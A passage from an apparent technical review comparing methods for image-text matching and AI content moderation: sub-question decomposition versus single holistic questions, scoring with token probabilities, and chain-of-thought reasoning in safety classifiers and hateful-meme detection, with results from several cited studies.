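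*Harm is not Universal* (Xu, Thieme and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to using the same criteria in both prompts, and it tests images rather than requests. Disability experts labelled 2,400 generated pictures of people with dwarfism or people who are blind or have low vision. The guidelines prohibit, for example, showing adults with dwarfism as children or fantasy characters. One prompt gave the model the guidelines and asked for a verdict with a rationale. The other asked yes-or-no questions drawn from the same guidelines, and the image was classified as unsafe if any answer differed from the expected one.

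On the dwarfism images, the questions raised GPT-4o's F1 from 0.19 to 0.78. Flagging every image would score about 0.55, so a greater tendency to answer "unsafe" can't explain the full gain. On the blindness images, GPT-4o mini had the best result with the questions, rising from 0.24 to 0.49, but flagging every image would score about the same. All the questions were in one prompt, so neither result is evidence that asking them separately helps.

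### Weighting the answers

Two recent studies of text suggest that elaborate aggregation rules add less than QGuard's table implies. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) reports an experiment that changed only the weights and the grouping, keeping the criteria and individual judgments the same. Neither change gave a consistent improvement. The gap between QGuard's graph and its average was 0.14 on one dataset and 0.21 on the other. Gaps this large are more likely to come from the threshold than from the graph.

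Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied models that check written responses against several criteria. Averaging the probabilities of "yes" put 74.6% of the groups of responses in exactly the right order, compared with 31.4% for counting the "yes" answers, partly because counting produces many ties. Keeping the probabilities would probably also help when combining answers about an image, although ranking responses is a different task from flagging images.

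Fan and colleagues also found that equal weights don't give criteria equal influence. A criterion has more effect on the total when the model's scores for good and bad responses are further apart on it. The researchers tried rescaling the scores to make these gaps equal, but this lowered the 74.6% to 71.7%, even though they used the true labels to do so. Rescaling a criterion with a small gap also magnifies its noise.

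*VISTAR* (2025) uses true-or-false questions to check whether a generated picture matches the user's request, with a fixed weight for each question and each level of questions. It predicted which of two pictures was better 87.2% of the time, more often than methods based on a single score. Choosing between two pictures requires no threshold, so this comparison avoids QGuard's main problem.

Labelled images make it possible to learn the weights instead. Bueno and colleagues trained a classifier on answers about memes, and it helped most outside English. The average F1 rose from 0.32 with a direct question to 0.72 on the Chinese memes, and from 0.21 to 0.67 on the Hindi ones. For English and Hindi, the most influential question was whether the topic was sexual orientation rather than gender identity. A "yes" helps to tell homophobic memes from transphobic ones, but isn't evidence of hate. Another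 question asked whether the meme criticises homophobia, and a "yes" to that suggests the meme is safe. A plain average would count a "yes" to either question as a sign of harm.

Only the classifier had labelled memes to learn from. *Verbalized Representation Learning for Interpretable Few-Shot Generalization* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gave both methods the same labels, although the task was to identify similar species of plants, fish and fungi. With ten training images per species, a simple classifier that used a 7-billion-parameter VLM's yes-or-no answers reached 58.5% accuracy, while fine-tuning the same VLM on the same images reached 43.9%. The paper reports whichever classifier did best, which slightly inflates the first figure, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of 15 points.

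The labelled requests used to fit QGuard's threshold could also be used to fit a logistic regression to the 35 answers. Comparing the regression with QGuard would show whether the hand-built graph works better than weights learned from the same labels.

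## Matching images to descriptions: one overall score against many small questions

QGuard's tests changed the threshold along with the questions, so we can't tell from them how much the questions helped. There is clearer evidence from tests of whether an image matches a written description, which developers use to measure how well an image generator follows its prompts. Researchers have scored the match both with one question about the whole description and with many sub-questions, using the same model on the same images. Many of the benchmarks only check whether the better match gets the higher score, so neither method needs a threshold on them.

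### Two scores for "the moon is over the cow"

*Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to split each description into its smallest claims, each about an object, an attribute, a relation or the picture as a whole. The model then turns each claim into a question whose expected answer is "yes" and records which questions depend on others. A VLM answers the questions, and the score is the share of "yes" answers.

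Without the dependencies between questions, a VLM may answer that a picture contains no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle is blue. The method, DSG for short, skips the colour question if the VLM has answered that there is no motorcycle, and counts it as another "no".

Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, proposed VQAScore, which asks a single question, such as "Does this figure show 'the moon is over the cow'?" The score is the probability of "Yes". VQAScore doesn't divide this by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", but doing so would barely change the score when the model assigns almost no probability to other words.

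DSG produces three questions for this description. The answers and probabilities here are invented.

| Picture | Is there a moon? | Is there a cow? | Is the moon over the cow? | DSG | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon above cow | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Cow above moon | Yes | Yes | No | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Moon, no cow | Yes | No | Skipped, counts as "no" | 0.33 | 0.05 |

Both methods rank the pictures correctly. Now suppose the model is less sure about the second picture and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55 on the last sub-question and on the VQAScore question. DSG records a "yes", so the first two pictures tie at 1.00. VQAScore still ranks them correctly, with scores of 0.80 and 0.55.

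Averaging the probabilities of the three sub-questions would also break the tie. If the moon and the cow each get 0.98 in both pictures, the averages are 0.92 and 0.84. But the gap shrinks from 0.25 to 0.08 because two of the three questions don't distinguish the pictures. A small error on one of the easy questions could then reverse the order.

### The single question won in 2024

Lin and colleagues ran both methods on the same three VLMs. Their hardest tests were Winoground and EqBen, where each example has two images and two similar descriptions. In Winoground, the descriptions use the same words in a different order. A method passes an example only if it scores each image higher with its own description and each description higher with its own image. A method that scored at random would pass 16.7% of the examples.

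| VLM | Winoground, DSG | Winoground, VQAScore | EqBen, DSG | EqBen, VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 14.0% | 28.5% | 15.7% | 38.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 15.5% | 29.8% | 20.0% | 35.0% |
| CLIP-FlanT5 | 9.8% | 46.0% | 11.4% | 47.9% |

DSG often did worse than random scores because a tie counts as a failure. Lin and colleagues trained CLIP-FlanT5 themselves for use with VQAScore, but the single question also did clearly better with the other two models.

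VQAScore's lead over DSG was smaller on simpler descriptions. With LLaVA-1.5, its AUC was only 0.02 to 0.03 higher than DSG's on three sets of images that people had labelled as matching their descriptions or not. With InstructBLIP on TIFA160, where people rated 800 images from 1 to 5, VQAScore ordered more pairs of images correctly (70.1% against 61.8%), but DSG had a higher linear correlation with the ratings (0.63 against 0.59).

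*Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (2024) found that its own question-based method agreed best with human ratings, though VQAScore was a strong baseline.

### Poor questions and lost probabilities

Lin and colleagues separated the effect of splitting from the effect of scoring by trying all four combinations on CLIP-FlanT5. These are the Winoground results:

| Question | Score from the written answer | Score from the probability of "Yes" |
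|---|---|---|
| DSG's sub-questions | 9.8% | 28.3% |
| Whole description | 15.3% | 46.0% |

VQAScore leads DSG by 36.2 points. Switching to probabilities accounts for 18.5 of those points if done before switching to the single question, and 30.7 if done after. So at least half of VQAScore's lead on this test came from keeping the probabilities, which multi-step questioning can do too. The remaining 17.7-point gap in the right-hand column is a fairer measure of how much DSG lost by splitting the description into questions.

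Some of that loss came from poor sub-questions. For "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", DSG asked whether "the someone" was happy, whether there was another person and whether there was a phone. A picture of an angry caller and a happy person sitting nearby could get three "yes" answers. The questions leave out which mood belongs to which person, just as the rule about the knight left out the relation between the wound and the blood.

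The questions can also omit exceptions. Another description has all the paper airplanes flying on a curved path except one. DSG generated the question "Is there one paper airplane?" The natural answer for a correct picture is "no", which lowers the picture's score.

Skipping questions had little to do with the outcome. With PaLI, the VLM that worked best for Cho and colleagues, skipping raised agreement with people on individual questions from 65.2% to 73.8%, but the correlation between the overall score and human ratings stayed at 0.57. A gate question can therefore make the separate answers more believable without improving the final score.

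### Retests on newer models

*DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with eleven recent VLMs on five benchmarks. VQAScore beat DSG in 52 of the 55 pairings of model and benchmark, tied in one and lost in two. But DSG was no longer the best way to ask sub-questions. A better way was to have the model write them directly from the description, without first listing claims, and average the probabilities of "Yes".

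These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B. The first three rows give the rank correlation with human ratings, which is 1 if the method orders the images exactly as people do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Benchmark | DSG | Direct sub-questions, averaged | VQAScore | DEPICT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench | 0.549 | 0.546 | 0.698 | 0.720 |
| TIFA160 | 0.673 | 0.762 | 0.737 | 0.780 |
| RichHF | 0.594 | 0.636 | 0.656 | 0.667 |
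| Winoground | 44.5% | 64.8% | 75.5% | 74.5% |
| NegBench | 34.7% | 19.1% | 84.7% | 86.9% |

The direct sub-questions beat VQAScore on TIFA160 with eight of the eleven models. On Winoground, they did much better than DSG but scored about 11 points below the single question.

Further tests on the same model support the explanations from 2024. Scoring the direct sub-questions by written answers instead of probabilities lowered the Winoground result from 64.8% to 48.5%. In a separate test, going back to DSG's list of claims lowered the score by 21 points. For 13% of the Winoground pairs, the list produced identical questions for both descriptions, so the answers could not distinguish them.

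Another problem appeared on NegBench, which asks which of four captions fits a photograph. Many of the captions say that something is absent, such as "a kitchen with no people". That caption fits when the answer to its sub-question, "Are there people?", is "no", but the scoring rule gives credit only for "yes". The direct sub-questions therefore scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

DEPICT corrects this by asking each sub-question twice, once about the image and once about the description alone. It rewards agreement:

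$$a = P_{\text{image}}(\text{Yes})\,P_{\text{text}}(\text{Yes}) + P_{\text{image}}(\text{No})\,P_{\text{text}}(\text{No})$$

Suppose the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are 0.05 and 0.95 for an image of an empty kitchen, and 0.02 and 0.98 for the caption. Under the new rule, the agreement is 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.93, whereas the old rule would score this correct image at 0.05. With the new rule, the sub-questions alone reached 88.3% on NegBench.

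The full DEPICT score is the average of this agreement score and VQAScore. It correlated best with human ratings on all three benchmarks in the table, although only the gain on GenAI-Bench was statistically clear. When the two scores disagreed about which of two GenAI-Bench images was better, the average was right 60% of the time, compared with 53% for VQAScore and 47% for the sub-questions. The two methods evidently make different mistakes. But averaging noisy scores often helps anyway, and Ramos and colleagues don't report a control that averages several rewordings of the single question.

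In *JoLT* (2026), a paper on image generation, DSG and VQAScore did not correlate strongly when both ran on Qwen3.6-27B, which also suggests that the methods measure different things.

Letting the model reason before answering raised VQAScore's result on Winoground from 75.5% to 78.2%, but lowered its correlation on a subset of GenAI-Bench from 0.712 to 0.664. Ramos and colleagues attribute the drop to ties between images, because reasoning again bunched the probabilities near 0 or 1.

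Roy, Leiter and Eger (2026), in *VisExMEM*, reached a different conclusion about splitting. They prompted the same models either to judge the whole description or to break it into claims, check each one and combine the results. Splitting raised the average over eight benchmarks by 3.6 to 5.1 points. With both prompts the model wrote down a score, and it did the splitting within one response, so this method is closer to chain-of-thought than to multi-step questioning.

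The written score also seems to have lowered the whole-description prompt's results. On Winoground, Qwen3.5-4B passed 28.2% of the examples with that prompt and 49.0% with splitting. Ramos and colleagues got 66.2% from the same model with VQAScore, which doesn't split the description. Splitting may therefore help most when the alternative is a single written number, as it is for users of a model whose provider doesn't reveal token probabilities.

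### Splitting only the doubtful questions

*Exploring Question Decomposition for Zero-Shot VQA* (Khan, BG and colleagues, 2023) studies ordinary questions about pictures. In its method, a model writes one sub-question, a VLM answers it, and the VLM then answers the original question again with the sub-question and its answer in the prompt. The method has no fixed rule for combining answers, so a misleading sub-answer can make the VLM change a correct first answer.

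This happened often. On A-OKVQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, the larger version of BLIP-2 initially answered about 53% correctly. When it wrote and answered its own sub-questions for every item, it corrected 14.1% of its wrong answers but made 26.4% of its right ones wrong. The corrections add 0.47 × 14.1 = 6.6 points and the new errors subtract 0.53 × 26.4 = 14.0 points, so accuracy would fall to about 46%.

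Khan and colleagues then used the probability of the first answer as a measure of confidence, and asked a sub-question only when that probability was below a threshold. Reconsidering the least confident 25% of the A-OKVQA answers raised accuracy by 1.9 points. CLUE similarly applies further reasoning only to uncertain conditions.

The reported gains are optimistic because Khan and colleagues give the result at the best threshold for each dataset. A threshold low enough to leave almost every answer unchanged was always available, so the results could not show a substantial loss. On two medical datasets, 99% of this model's answers were reconsidered at the best threshold. Accuracy rose by more than 20 points there, but only about 5% of the first answers were correct, so few correct answers could be lost.

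Another of their experiments helps to separate splitting from clearer criteria. They gave BLIP-2 sub-questions that people had written for about 22,000 harder questions:

| Text added to the original question | Accuracy, larger BLIP-2 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.1% |
| Sub-question without an answer | 84.1% |
| Sub-question with the model's own answer | 83.9% |
| Sub-question with a human answer | 89.8% |

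Just showing the model the sub-question raised accuracy by 5 points, and having it answer the sub-question first added nothing. The smaller BLIP-2 gained slightly from its own answers, scoring 84.0% with them and 83.3% without. In both cases, most of the benefit came from pointing the model to a relevant fact, which a single prompt with good criteria could also do.

### From descriptions to policies

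The argument for keeping probabilities also applies to moderation, where CLUE's ablation showed a large effect from scoring, but the size of the benefit may differ. Every tie counts as an error on Winoground, whereas a moderation system can give two images the same score without harm if both are on the correct side of the threshold. But a moderation system needs a threshold that works across images, which Winoground doesn't test.

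A better sub-question can combine parts of a policy whose relation would be lost if they were split. In the knight example, "Is an open wound bleeding?" would replace the separate questions about wounds and blood. As with NegBench's captions, the aggregation rule must also specify which answer to each question counts against the image.

DSG has to generate new questions for every description, but moderators can use the same policy questions for millions of images, so people can check them and remove bad ones. DSG's poor questions are therefore weak evidence against using a carefully written list.

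VQAScore's success is equally weak evidence for putting a whole policy into one question. A GenAI-Bench description produces about five sub-questions on average, and a good image should satisfy all of them. CLUE's policy has 14 rules, and an image that breaks any one of them is unsafe. Averaging the answers to separate questions could hide that violation, as with QGuard's questions, while a single question makes the model search for every possible violation at once. Many policies also contain conditions and exceptions, which are rarer in descriptions.

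Even with matched prompts, the better method can depend on the dataset. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) tested how well language models judge whether a reference text supports an answer. Judging the whole answer was 7 to 16 points more accurate than splitting it into parts on one dataset, and 2 to 7 points more accurate on another. On a third dataset, splitting did at least as well for every model.

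## Writing out reasoning before the verdict: safety classifiers and hateful memes

Chain-of-thought also makes a model work in steps, but the model chooses the steps. Its results on images so far are poor. It lowered accuracy in seven of CLUE's eight comparisons and lowered Qwen3-VL-30B's score on English memes from 0.77 to 0.67.

Studies of text tasks had already often found that chain-of-thought helps little outside mathematics and logic. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought with direct answers. On average, reasoning added 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8, which the researchers don't count as a success because chain-of-thought uses more computation. Their own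 tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, up to 95% of the gain came from questions that contained an equals sign or led the model to write one.

Reasoning helped mainly with carrying out the steps of a calculation, and a conventional solver did that even better. Moderation includes a small step of this kind when conditions are combined with AND and OR. One of the few other tests where reasoning helped a lot required models to judge two separate moral scenarios in one question, so they also had to combine two answers. Reasoning may therefore help when a single prompt contains a rule with several conditions. In multi-step questioning, the aggregation rule combines the answers, and the result is correct if the separate answers are right.

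Many newer models reason before they answer by default, so prompting them to reason adds less. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports that telling such models to think step by step gave only marginal gains. Worked examples of reasoning made them clearly worse, perhaps because imitating the examples' style and format distracted them from the problem.

Large models also seem to gain more from reasoning than the 2024 results suggest. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), which tests text classification, reasoning raised Kimi-K2's score from 88.2 to 90.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 83.6 to 87.8. Large models benefited especially on subjective tasks, but direct answers remained competitive on many others.

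### Higher accuracy, lower recall

These results are all averages that give little weight to false alarms. A moderation service may have to keep its false-positive rate below 1%, and a method that is better on average can be worse under that limit. *Reasoning's Razor*, an Apple study by Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), tested this on text.

One task was to classify requests to a chatbot, or its responses, as safe or unsafe. The other was hallucination detection, where the model decides whether the documents supplied with a question support the answer. The safety task had nine test sets, including ToxicChat and WildGuard, and the hallucination task had six.

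| Group | Models | How the researchers switched reasoning on or off |
|---|---|---|
| General models | Llama-3 (1B and 8B), Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B) | The prompt asked for reasoning or for the label alone |
| Reasoning models | QwQ-32B, a 32B version of DeepSeek-R1, K2-Think | They reason by default; an empty reasoning section switched this off |
| Fine-tuned models | Llama-3-8B for safety, Lynx 8B and 70B for hallucinations | The prompt asked for reasoning or for the label alone |

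In both conditions, the score was the equivalent of the yes-probability for the two labels. The researchers read it either immediately or after the model finished reasoning. They measured accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, and recall with the threshold raised until at most 1% of safe texts scored above it.

Reasoning generally improved accuracy, by up to 11.1% among the fine-tuned models, but it usually lowered recall when false positives were limited to 1%. With reasoning, the fine-tuned safety model had an accuracy of 80.6% and caught 76.9% of the unsafe texts, but it also flagged 15.3% of the safe ones. Under the 1% limit, it caught 13.8% of the unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0% without it.

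Part of that gap came from the fine-tuning. Chegini and colleagues report that fine-tuning lowered recall at the strict threshold by 15.7% with reasoning and raised it by 8.2% without. If these are percentage points, the original Llama-3-8B caught about 29.5% with reasoning and about 31.8% without, a much smaller gap. But fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because QwQ-32B, which had no safety fine-tuning, caught 16.8% with reasoning and 30.6% without, and reasoning lowered its recall on all nine safety tests.

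The gap narrowed when the researchers allowed 3% or 5% false positives. Even at 1%, reasoning did better on some hallucination tests. On CovidQA, it raised QwQ-32B's recall from 26.6% to 70.6%, because the model's false positive rate there was already low (2.4% at the ordinary threshold).

### How both results can be true

Suppose a classifier scores 100 unsafe and 100 safe texts, first without reasoning and then with it. The counts are invented.

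| | Unsafe flagged at 0.5 | Safe flagged at 0.5 | Accuracy | Unsafe flagged if only one safe text may be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 70 | 25 | 72.5% | 40 |
| With reasoning | 80 | 10 | 85% | About 15 |

Without reasoning, 25 safe texts are wrongly flagged with scores above 0.5, but 24 of them score between 0.5 and 0.8. A threshold of 0.8 therefore removes all but one of the false alarms and still catches 40 unsafe texts.

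With reasoning, the classifier makes fewer mistakes, but all 90 texts it flags score above 0.98, and the ten safe ones are scattered at random among the 80 unsafe ones. When the texts are ranked from highest score to lowest, a safe one appears after every seven or so unsafe ones. The threshold has to be set just above the second safe text, so the classifier catches only about 15 unsafe texts.

Extreme scores alone would not lower recall. If reasoning turned every 0.7 into 0.99 and every 0.8 into 0.995, the texts would stay in the same order, and a new threshold would give the same recall. Recall falls only when some safe texts score higher than most of the unsafe ones.

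Chegini and colleagues traced how this happens by stopping the reasoning after each token and reading the score. For one safe request, the estimated probability of being unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning continued. The final score therefore reflects how well the label fits the preceding reasoning, and that reasoning can be wrong from its first sentence.

They also averaged these scores over many false positives, and the averages rose towards 1. Selection explains some of this rise, because a safe text counts as a false positive only if its final score is above 0.5, but it doesn't explain why the scores ended so close to 1. The overall distributions are better evidence. For the fine-tuned safety model, most scores with reasoning were below 0.1 or above 0.9, while many scores without it were between 0.3 and 0.7.

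### Stated confidence and a combined score

Some providers don't reveal token probabilities, so a user has to ask the model how confident it is. Chegini and colleagues compared these self-reported scores with scores based on token probabilities on QwQ-32B, using a prompt that asked for a label and a confidence from 0 to 100. The table gives average recall at a 1% false positive rate on the safety tests.

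| Score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Reasoning improved the stated confidence, but the token probabilities without reasoning were still about twice as good. On several tests, stated confidence detected no unsafe texts, because models tend to use only a few round numbers. If 2% of the safe texts get the model's highest number, any threshold that flags something also flags those texts and exceeds the 1% limit.

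The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to tell the model to answer "unsafe" only if its certainty reached a threshold, such as 90%. On ToxicChat, this raised recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think, but direct answers still did better overall.

The second remedy, averaging the scores with and without reasoning, worked better. Suppose a safe text scores 0.55 without reasoning and 0.99 with it, while an unsafe text scores 0.85 and 0.99. The scores with reasoning tie, but the averages are 0.77 and 0.92, so the unsafe text correctly ranks higher. On CovidQA, the average reached a recall of 79.2%, higher than either score alone. A service that already uses reasoning would need only one more short query.

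Chegini and colleagues report this combination for hallucination detection, not for safety. Liu and colleagues at Meta average several reasonings about the same text, which neither remedy does. Recall at 1% is also noisy, because in a test set with 400 safe texts, the five highest-scoring ones determine the threshold.

### Looking and inferring

The Apple study didn't include images. Reasoning about images can also go wrong because the model misjudges what it sees. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with chain-of-thought on 12 kinds of image task, using 14 VLMs that don't reason by default.

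| Task | Average change with chain-of-thought |
|---|---|
| Locating an object in the picture | −4.6% |
| Answering questions that need outside knowledge | −3.3% |
| Counting objects | −4.8% |
| Mathematics with diagrams | +6.1% |
| Science questions | +2.9% |
| Comparing several images | +4.9% |

On logic and algorithm puzzles, writing out reasoning tended to help larger models and often hurt smaller ones. It hurt on tasks that depend on seeing or knowing something, and helped on tasks where the model has to work something out from what it has seen. Most sub-questions in moderation, such as whether a weapon is visible, are of the first kind. CLUE's results fit this pattern only in part, because its final reasoning step helped when it was unclear whether a visual condition was met.

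Jin and colleagues also divided each chain of thought into ten parts and had GPT-4.1 mark where the model expressed doubt about its logic and where it expressed doubt about its reading of the image. Doubts about the logic increased towards the middle and then declined, while doubts about the image became steadily rarer. The models' attention also shifted gradually from the image to their own text. A model that mistakes a red banner for blood in its first sentence is therefore unlikely to correct the mistake later.

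In another test, the researchers hid important parts of the images behind mosaics. The models wrote that they were unsure more often, but seldom declined to answer. A moderator can't rely on written doubts to send a blurred or cropped image to a human reviewer, since the model will usually give a verdict anyway.

The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may be better at examining images. The open reasoning models had little advantage over the models they were built from, possibly because their training consisted mostly of mathematics. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking gained much more, including 24.7% on algorithm puzzles, so how a model is trained to reason matters a great deal.

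### Prompting for reasoning on hateful memes

Chain-of-thought reasoning should help with memes, because a picture and words that are harmless separately can be hateful together. In an invented example, the caption "Some of us were born to serve" is a pun over a photograph of a tennis player, but racist over a photograph of people from an ethnic minority. After recognising the people, a model still has to infer what the caption implies about them.

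*ExPO-HM* (Mei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three collections of memes. Hateful Memes is a benchmark from Facebook in which a model usually has to consider the picture and text together. MAMI covers misogyny, and PrideMM covers the LGBTQ+ movement. The results below are macro-F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for the hateful and harmless classes, out of 100) for Qwen2.5-VL before any training on memes.

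| Model and prompt | Hateful Memes | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, direct | 53.1 | 61.1 | 58.6 |
| 3B, reasoning first | 52.5 | 58.7 | 52.6 |
| 7B, direct | 59.8 | 63.4 | 65.2 |
| 7B, reasoning first | 65.9 | 63.9 | 59.4 |

The smaller model did worse with reasoning on all three datasets. The larger model gained six points on Hateful Memes but lost six on PrideMM, so the effect of reasoning depended on the dataset even for the same model.

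In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test of nine models on Hateful Memes. They switched off built-in reasoning in the direct condition. Chain-of-thought raised macro-F1 for seven of the nine models, by 2.2 points on average. GPT-4.1's score rose from 70.0 to 71.9, while Llama 4 Scout's fell from 58.0 to 54.5.

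Accuracy rose by only about 0.8 points on average. Macro-F1 improved mostly because the models caught more hateful memes, but some models also produced more false alarms. Llama-3.2-11B gained 4.5 points of macro-F1 while its accuracy fell from 64.2% to 60.0%. A lower threshold on the direct answers might have had a similar effect, as with CLUE's baselines, but the test didn't include one.

The gains were larger on ArMeme, a collection of Arabic memes with four labels (propaganda, not propaganda, not a meme, and other), where macro-F1 rose by 7.9 points on average. Kmainasi and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning is essential for such a task, and name GPT-4.1 as the only exception. Their table shows a second exception, Llama 4 Scout, whose macro-F1 fell from 34.0 to 28.4.

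Much of the average gain came from correcting very bad direct answers. When Llama-3.2-11B answered directly, it labelled about 95% of the test items "not a meme" and its accuracy was 7.0%. Reasoning raised its accuracy to 35.3%, but always answering "not propaganda" would have scored 65.8%. Reasoning seems to have helped some models interpret the labels correctly, which a clearer prompt might also have done.

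### Training a model to reason

Training on labelled memes changed the results far more than prompting did. These are further results from Mei and colleagues for the 7B model.

| Training | How it gives the verdict | Hateful Memes | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Directly | 75.0 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| Labels | After reasoning | 74.5 | 72.8 | 68.3 |
| Labels, then standard reinforcement learning | After reasoning | 74.5 | 76.8 | 73.2 |
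| RA-HMD, an earlier system that also retrieves similar memes | Directly | 80.2 | 81.0 | 77.8 |
| ExPO-HM | After reasoning | 81.1 | 82.3 | 78.7 |

Training on labels alone improved the direct answers by 10 to 15 points. Prompting the trained model to explain itself before answering then lowered its scores by 0.5 to 7.3 points. Standard reinforcement learning, which lets the model try several lines of reasoning and rewards those that end in the right label, didn't fully make up the loss. The new system, ExPO-HM, was the first in these tests to beat the direct answers while reasoning before the verdict.

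ExPO-HM adds three things:

1. While the model learns detailed labels, such as the kind of attack and the group it targets, its prompt includes a written policy manual that describes them.
2. Reinforcement learning begins with these detailed labels and mixes in the hateful-or-harmless question only in the second half.
3. An extra reward depends on how certain the verdict is once the reasoning is complete.

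For a yes-or-no verdict, the uncertainty behind the third addition is the entropy

$$H = -p \ln p - (1-p) \ln (1-p)$$

where $p$ is the yes-probability after the reasoning. It is 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.06 when $p$ is 0.99. A correct verdict earns the full bonus of 0.2 if $H$ is at most 0.1, which means a probability of about 0.98 or more for the chosen answer. An equally certain wrong verdict loses 0.05, and a wrong verdict can earn the bonus only by being uncertain.

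The version without these additions had already learned the detailed labels. On Hateful Memes, adding the policy manual raised its macro-F1 from 74.5 to 75.8, changing the order of training raised it to 78.4, and adding the certainty reward raised it to 81.1. The manual helped by making the criteria clearer. The direct-answer model in the table had neither the manual nor reinforcement learning, so its 6-point deficit can't all be due to the lack of reasoning. ExPO-HM beat RA-HMD, the stronger direct system, by only 0.9 to 1.3 points. Its reasoning is also short, with responses averaging 52 tokens, or a few sentences, under the new order of training.

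Rewarding certainty could lower recall at a strict threshold. On the validation memes, ExPO-HM's average entropy was 0.019 for correct verdicts and 0.048 for wrong ones. Entropy should be higher for wrong verdicts, but 0.048 still corresponds to a probability of about 0.99, so most of the wrong verdicts were probably very confident. The same pattern lowered recall in the Apple study. Mei and colleagues show that ExPO-HM's scores are better calibrated than those from standard reinforcement learning, meaning that the scores are closer to the actual chance of being right. They don't report recall at a low false-positive rate, which would be a more useful test for moderation.

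Kmainasi and colleagues separated the effects of reasoning examples and reinforcement learning on another model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning examples from prompts that included the correct labels. The table gives accuracy on the 2,000 test memes in the Hateful Memes dataset.

| Training | No reasoning examples | With reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, detailed labels and explanations | 78.1% | 79.2% |
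| The same, then reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 81.2% |

With the reasoning examples, the model classified 22 more memes correctly before reinforcement learning and two more afterwards, but with a single training run per setting, neither difference means much. Reinforcement learning added 2 to 3 points in both columns. It also tended to shorten the reasoning, sometimes to nothing, while the reward kept rising, so the model could evidently earn most of its reward without reasoning at length. The researchers had to add a separate reward for writing enough reasoning, which brought accuracy to 82.0%.

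The best of these models caught 72.9% of the hateful memes and flagged 12.5% of the harmless ones. A service that can flag at most 1% of harmless memes would need a much stricter threshold, and the model's recall at that threshold is unknown.

The best evidence for training on reasoning comes from Gu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Recognition to Reasoning*. They combined five older collections into MemeMind, a dataset of 43,223 memes, and gave each meme a new label and a written analysis. They then trained one version of their detector, MemeGuard, on the labels alone and another on both the labels and the analyses.

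| Training data | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 85.0% | 83.0% | 82.0% |
| Labels and written analyses | 87.4% | 84.0% | 87.5% |

The published figures imply that both versions flagged about 13% of the harmless memes, so the analyses raised recall by more than 5 points without increasing false alarms, which a change of threshold can't explain. But each analysis also states which of five kinds of harm apply and why, which the labels alone don't. The gain may therefore come from the more detailed criteria rather than from writing out the reasoning. Training on the five categories as plain labels would help separate these two explanations.

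Without training on MemeMind, GPT-5.5 caught 57% of the harmful memes and Qwen3.6-plus caught 51%. They flagged only about 6% and 3% of the harmless ones, so part of the difference is that they were less likely to flag any meme. They may also have used a narrower definition of harm. Gu and colleagues' definitions were so different from earlier ones that relabelling changed 36% of the labels from Hateful Memes. The table gives only one result for each model, so it doesn't show whether reasoning affected the results.

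Small trained classifiers that don't reason remain competitive. In *Small Cues, Big Consequences*, Sharma and Patil (2026) trained one on CLIP features and compared it with VLMs that had not been trained for the task. On harmful memes, the classifier was 86.9% accurate and Gemma 3 12B was 62.7% accurate. On hateful memes, the classifier led by only one point, 71.4% to 70.4%. The gain from training on a particular collection's labels evidently varies a lot, and it can easily outweigh the effect of reasoning.

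### Arguing both sides

Another way to use reasoning is to make the model argue for both verdicts. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *EVL-MCoT*, told a VLM to explain why a meme was hateful and, separately, why it was harmless. A trained classifier then compared both explanations with the image. Because the VLM never chose a verdict, its initial judgment couldn't decide the outcome, but one of the two explanations always defended a wrong answer.

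Accuracy on new memes from Hateful Memes was about 76% with three explanations for each side and 67.4% with one. The paper labels the version with one explanation for each side "w/o CoT", but that version still contains two explanations in total, so the difference measures the value of extra explanations and the extra computation needed to generate them. A version with no explanations would show whether they help at all.

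### Reasons for reviewers and appeals

Apart from any effect on accuracy, written reasoning can explain a verdict to reviewers and users. A human reviewer who sees only "hateful, 0.93" has to work out what the system objected to, and a user who appeals needs to know which rule the picture supposedly broke. Mei and colleagues cite earlier research by Calabrese and colleagues in which structured explanations made moderators faster.

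Multi-step questioning also gives reasons, as a list of conditions that the image met. The list is easy to check, but it can contain only what someone thought to ask. None of UGCG-Guard's questions would reveal the double meaning of "born to serve". Free reasoning can reveal such a meaning, which is the strongest argument for using it on memes, coded symbols and sarcasm.

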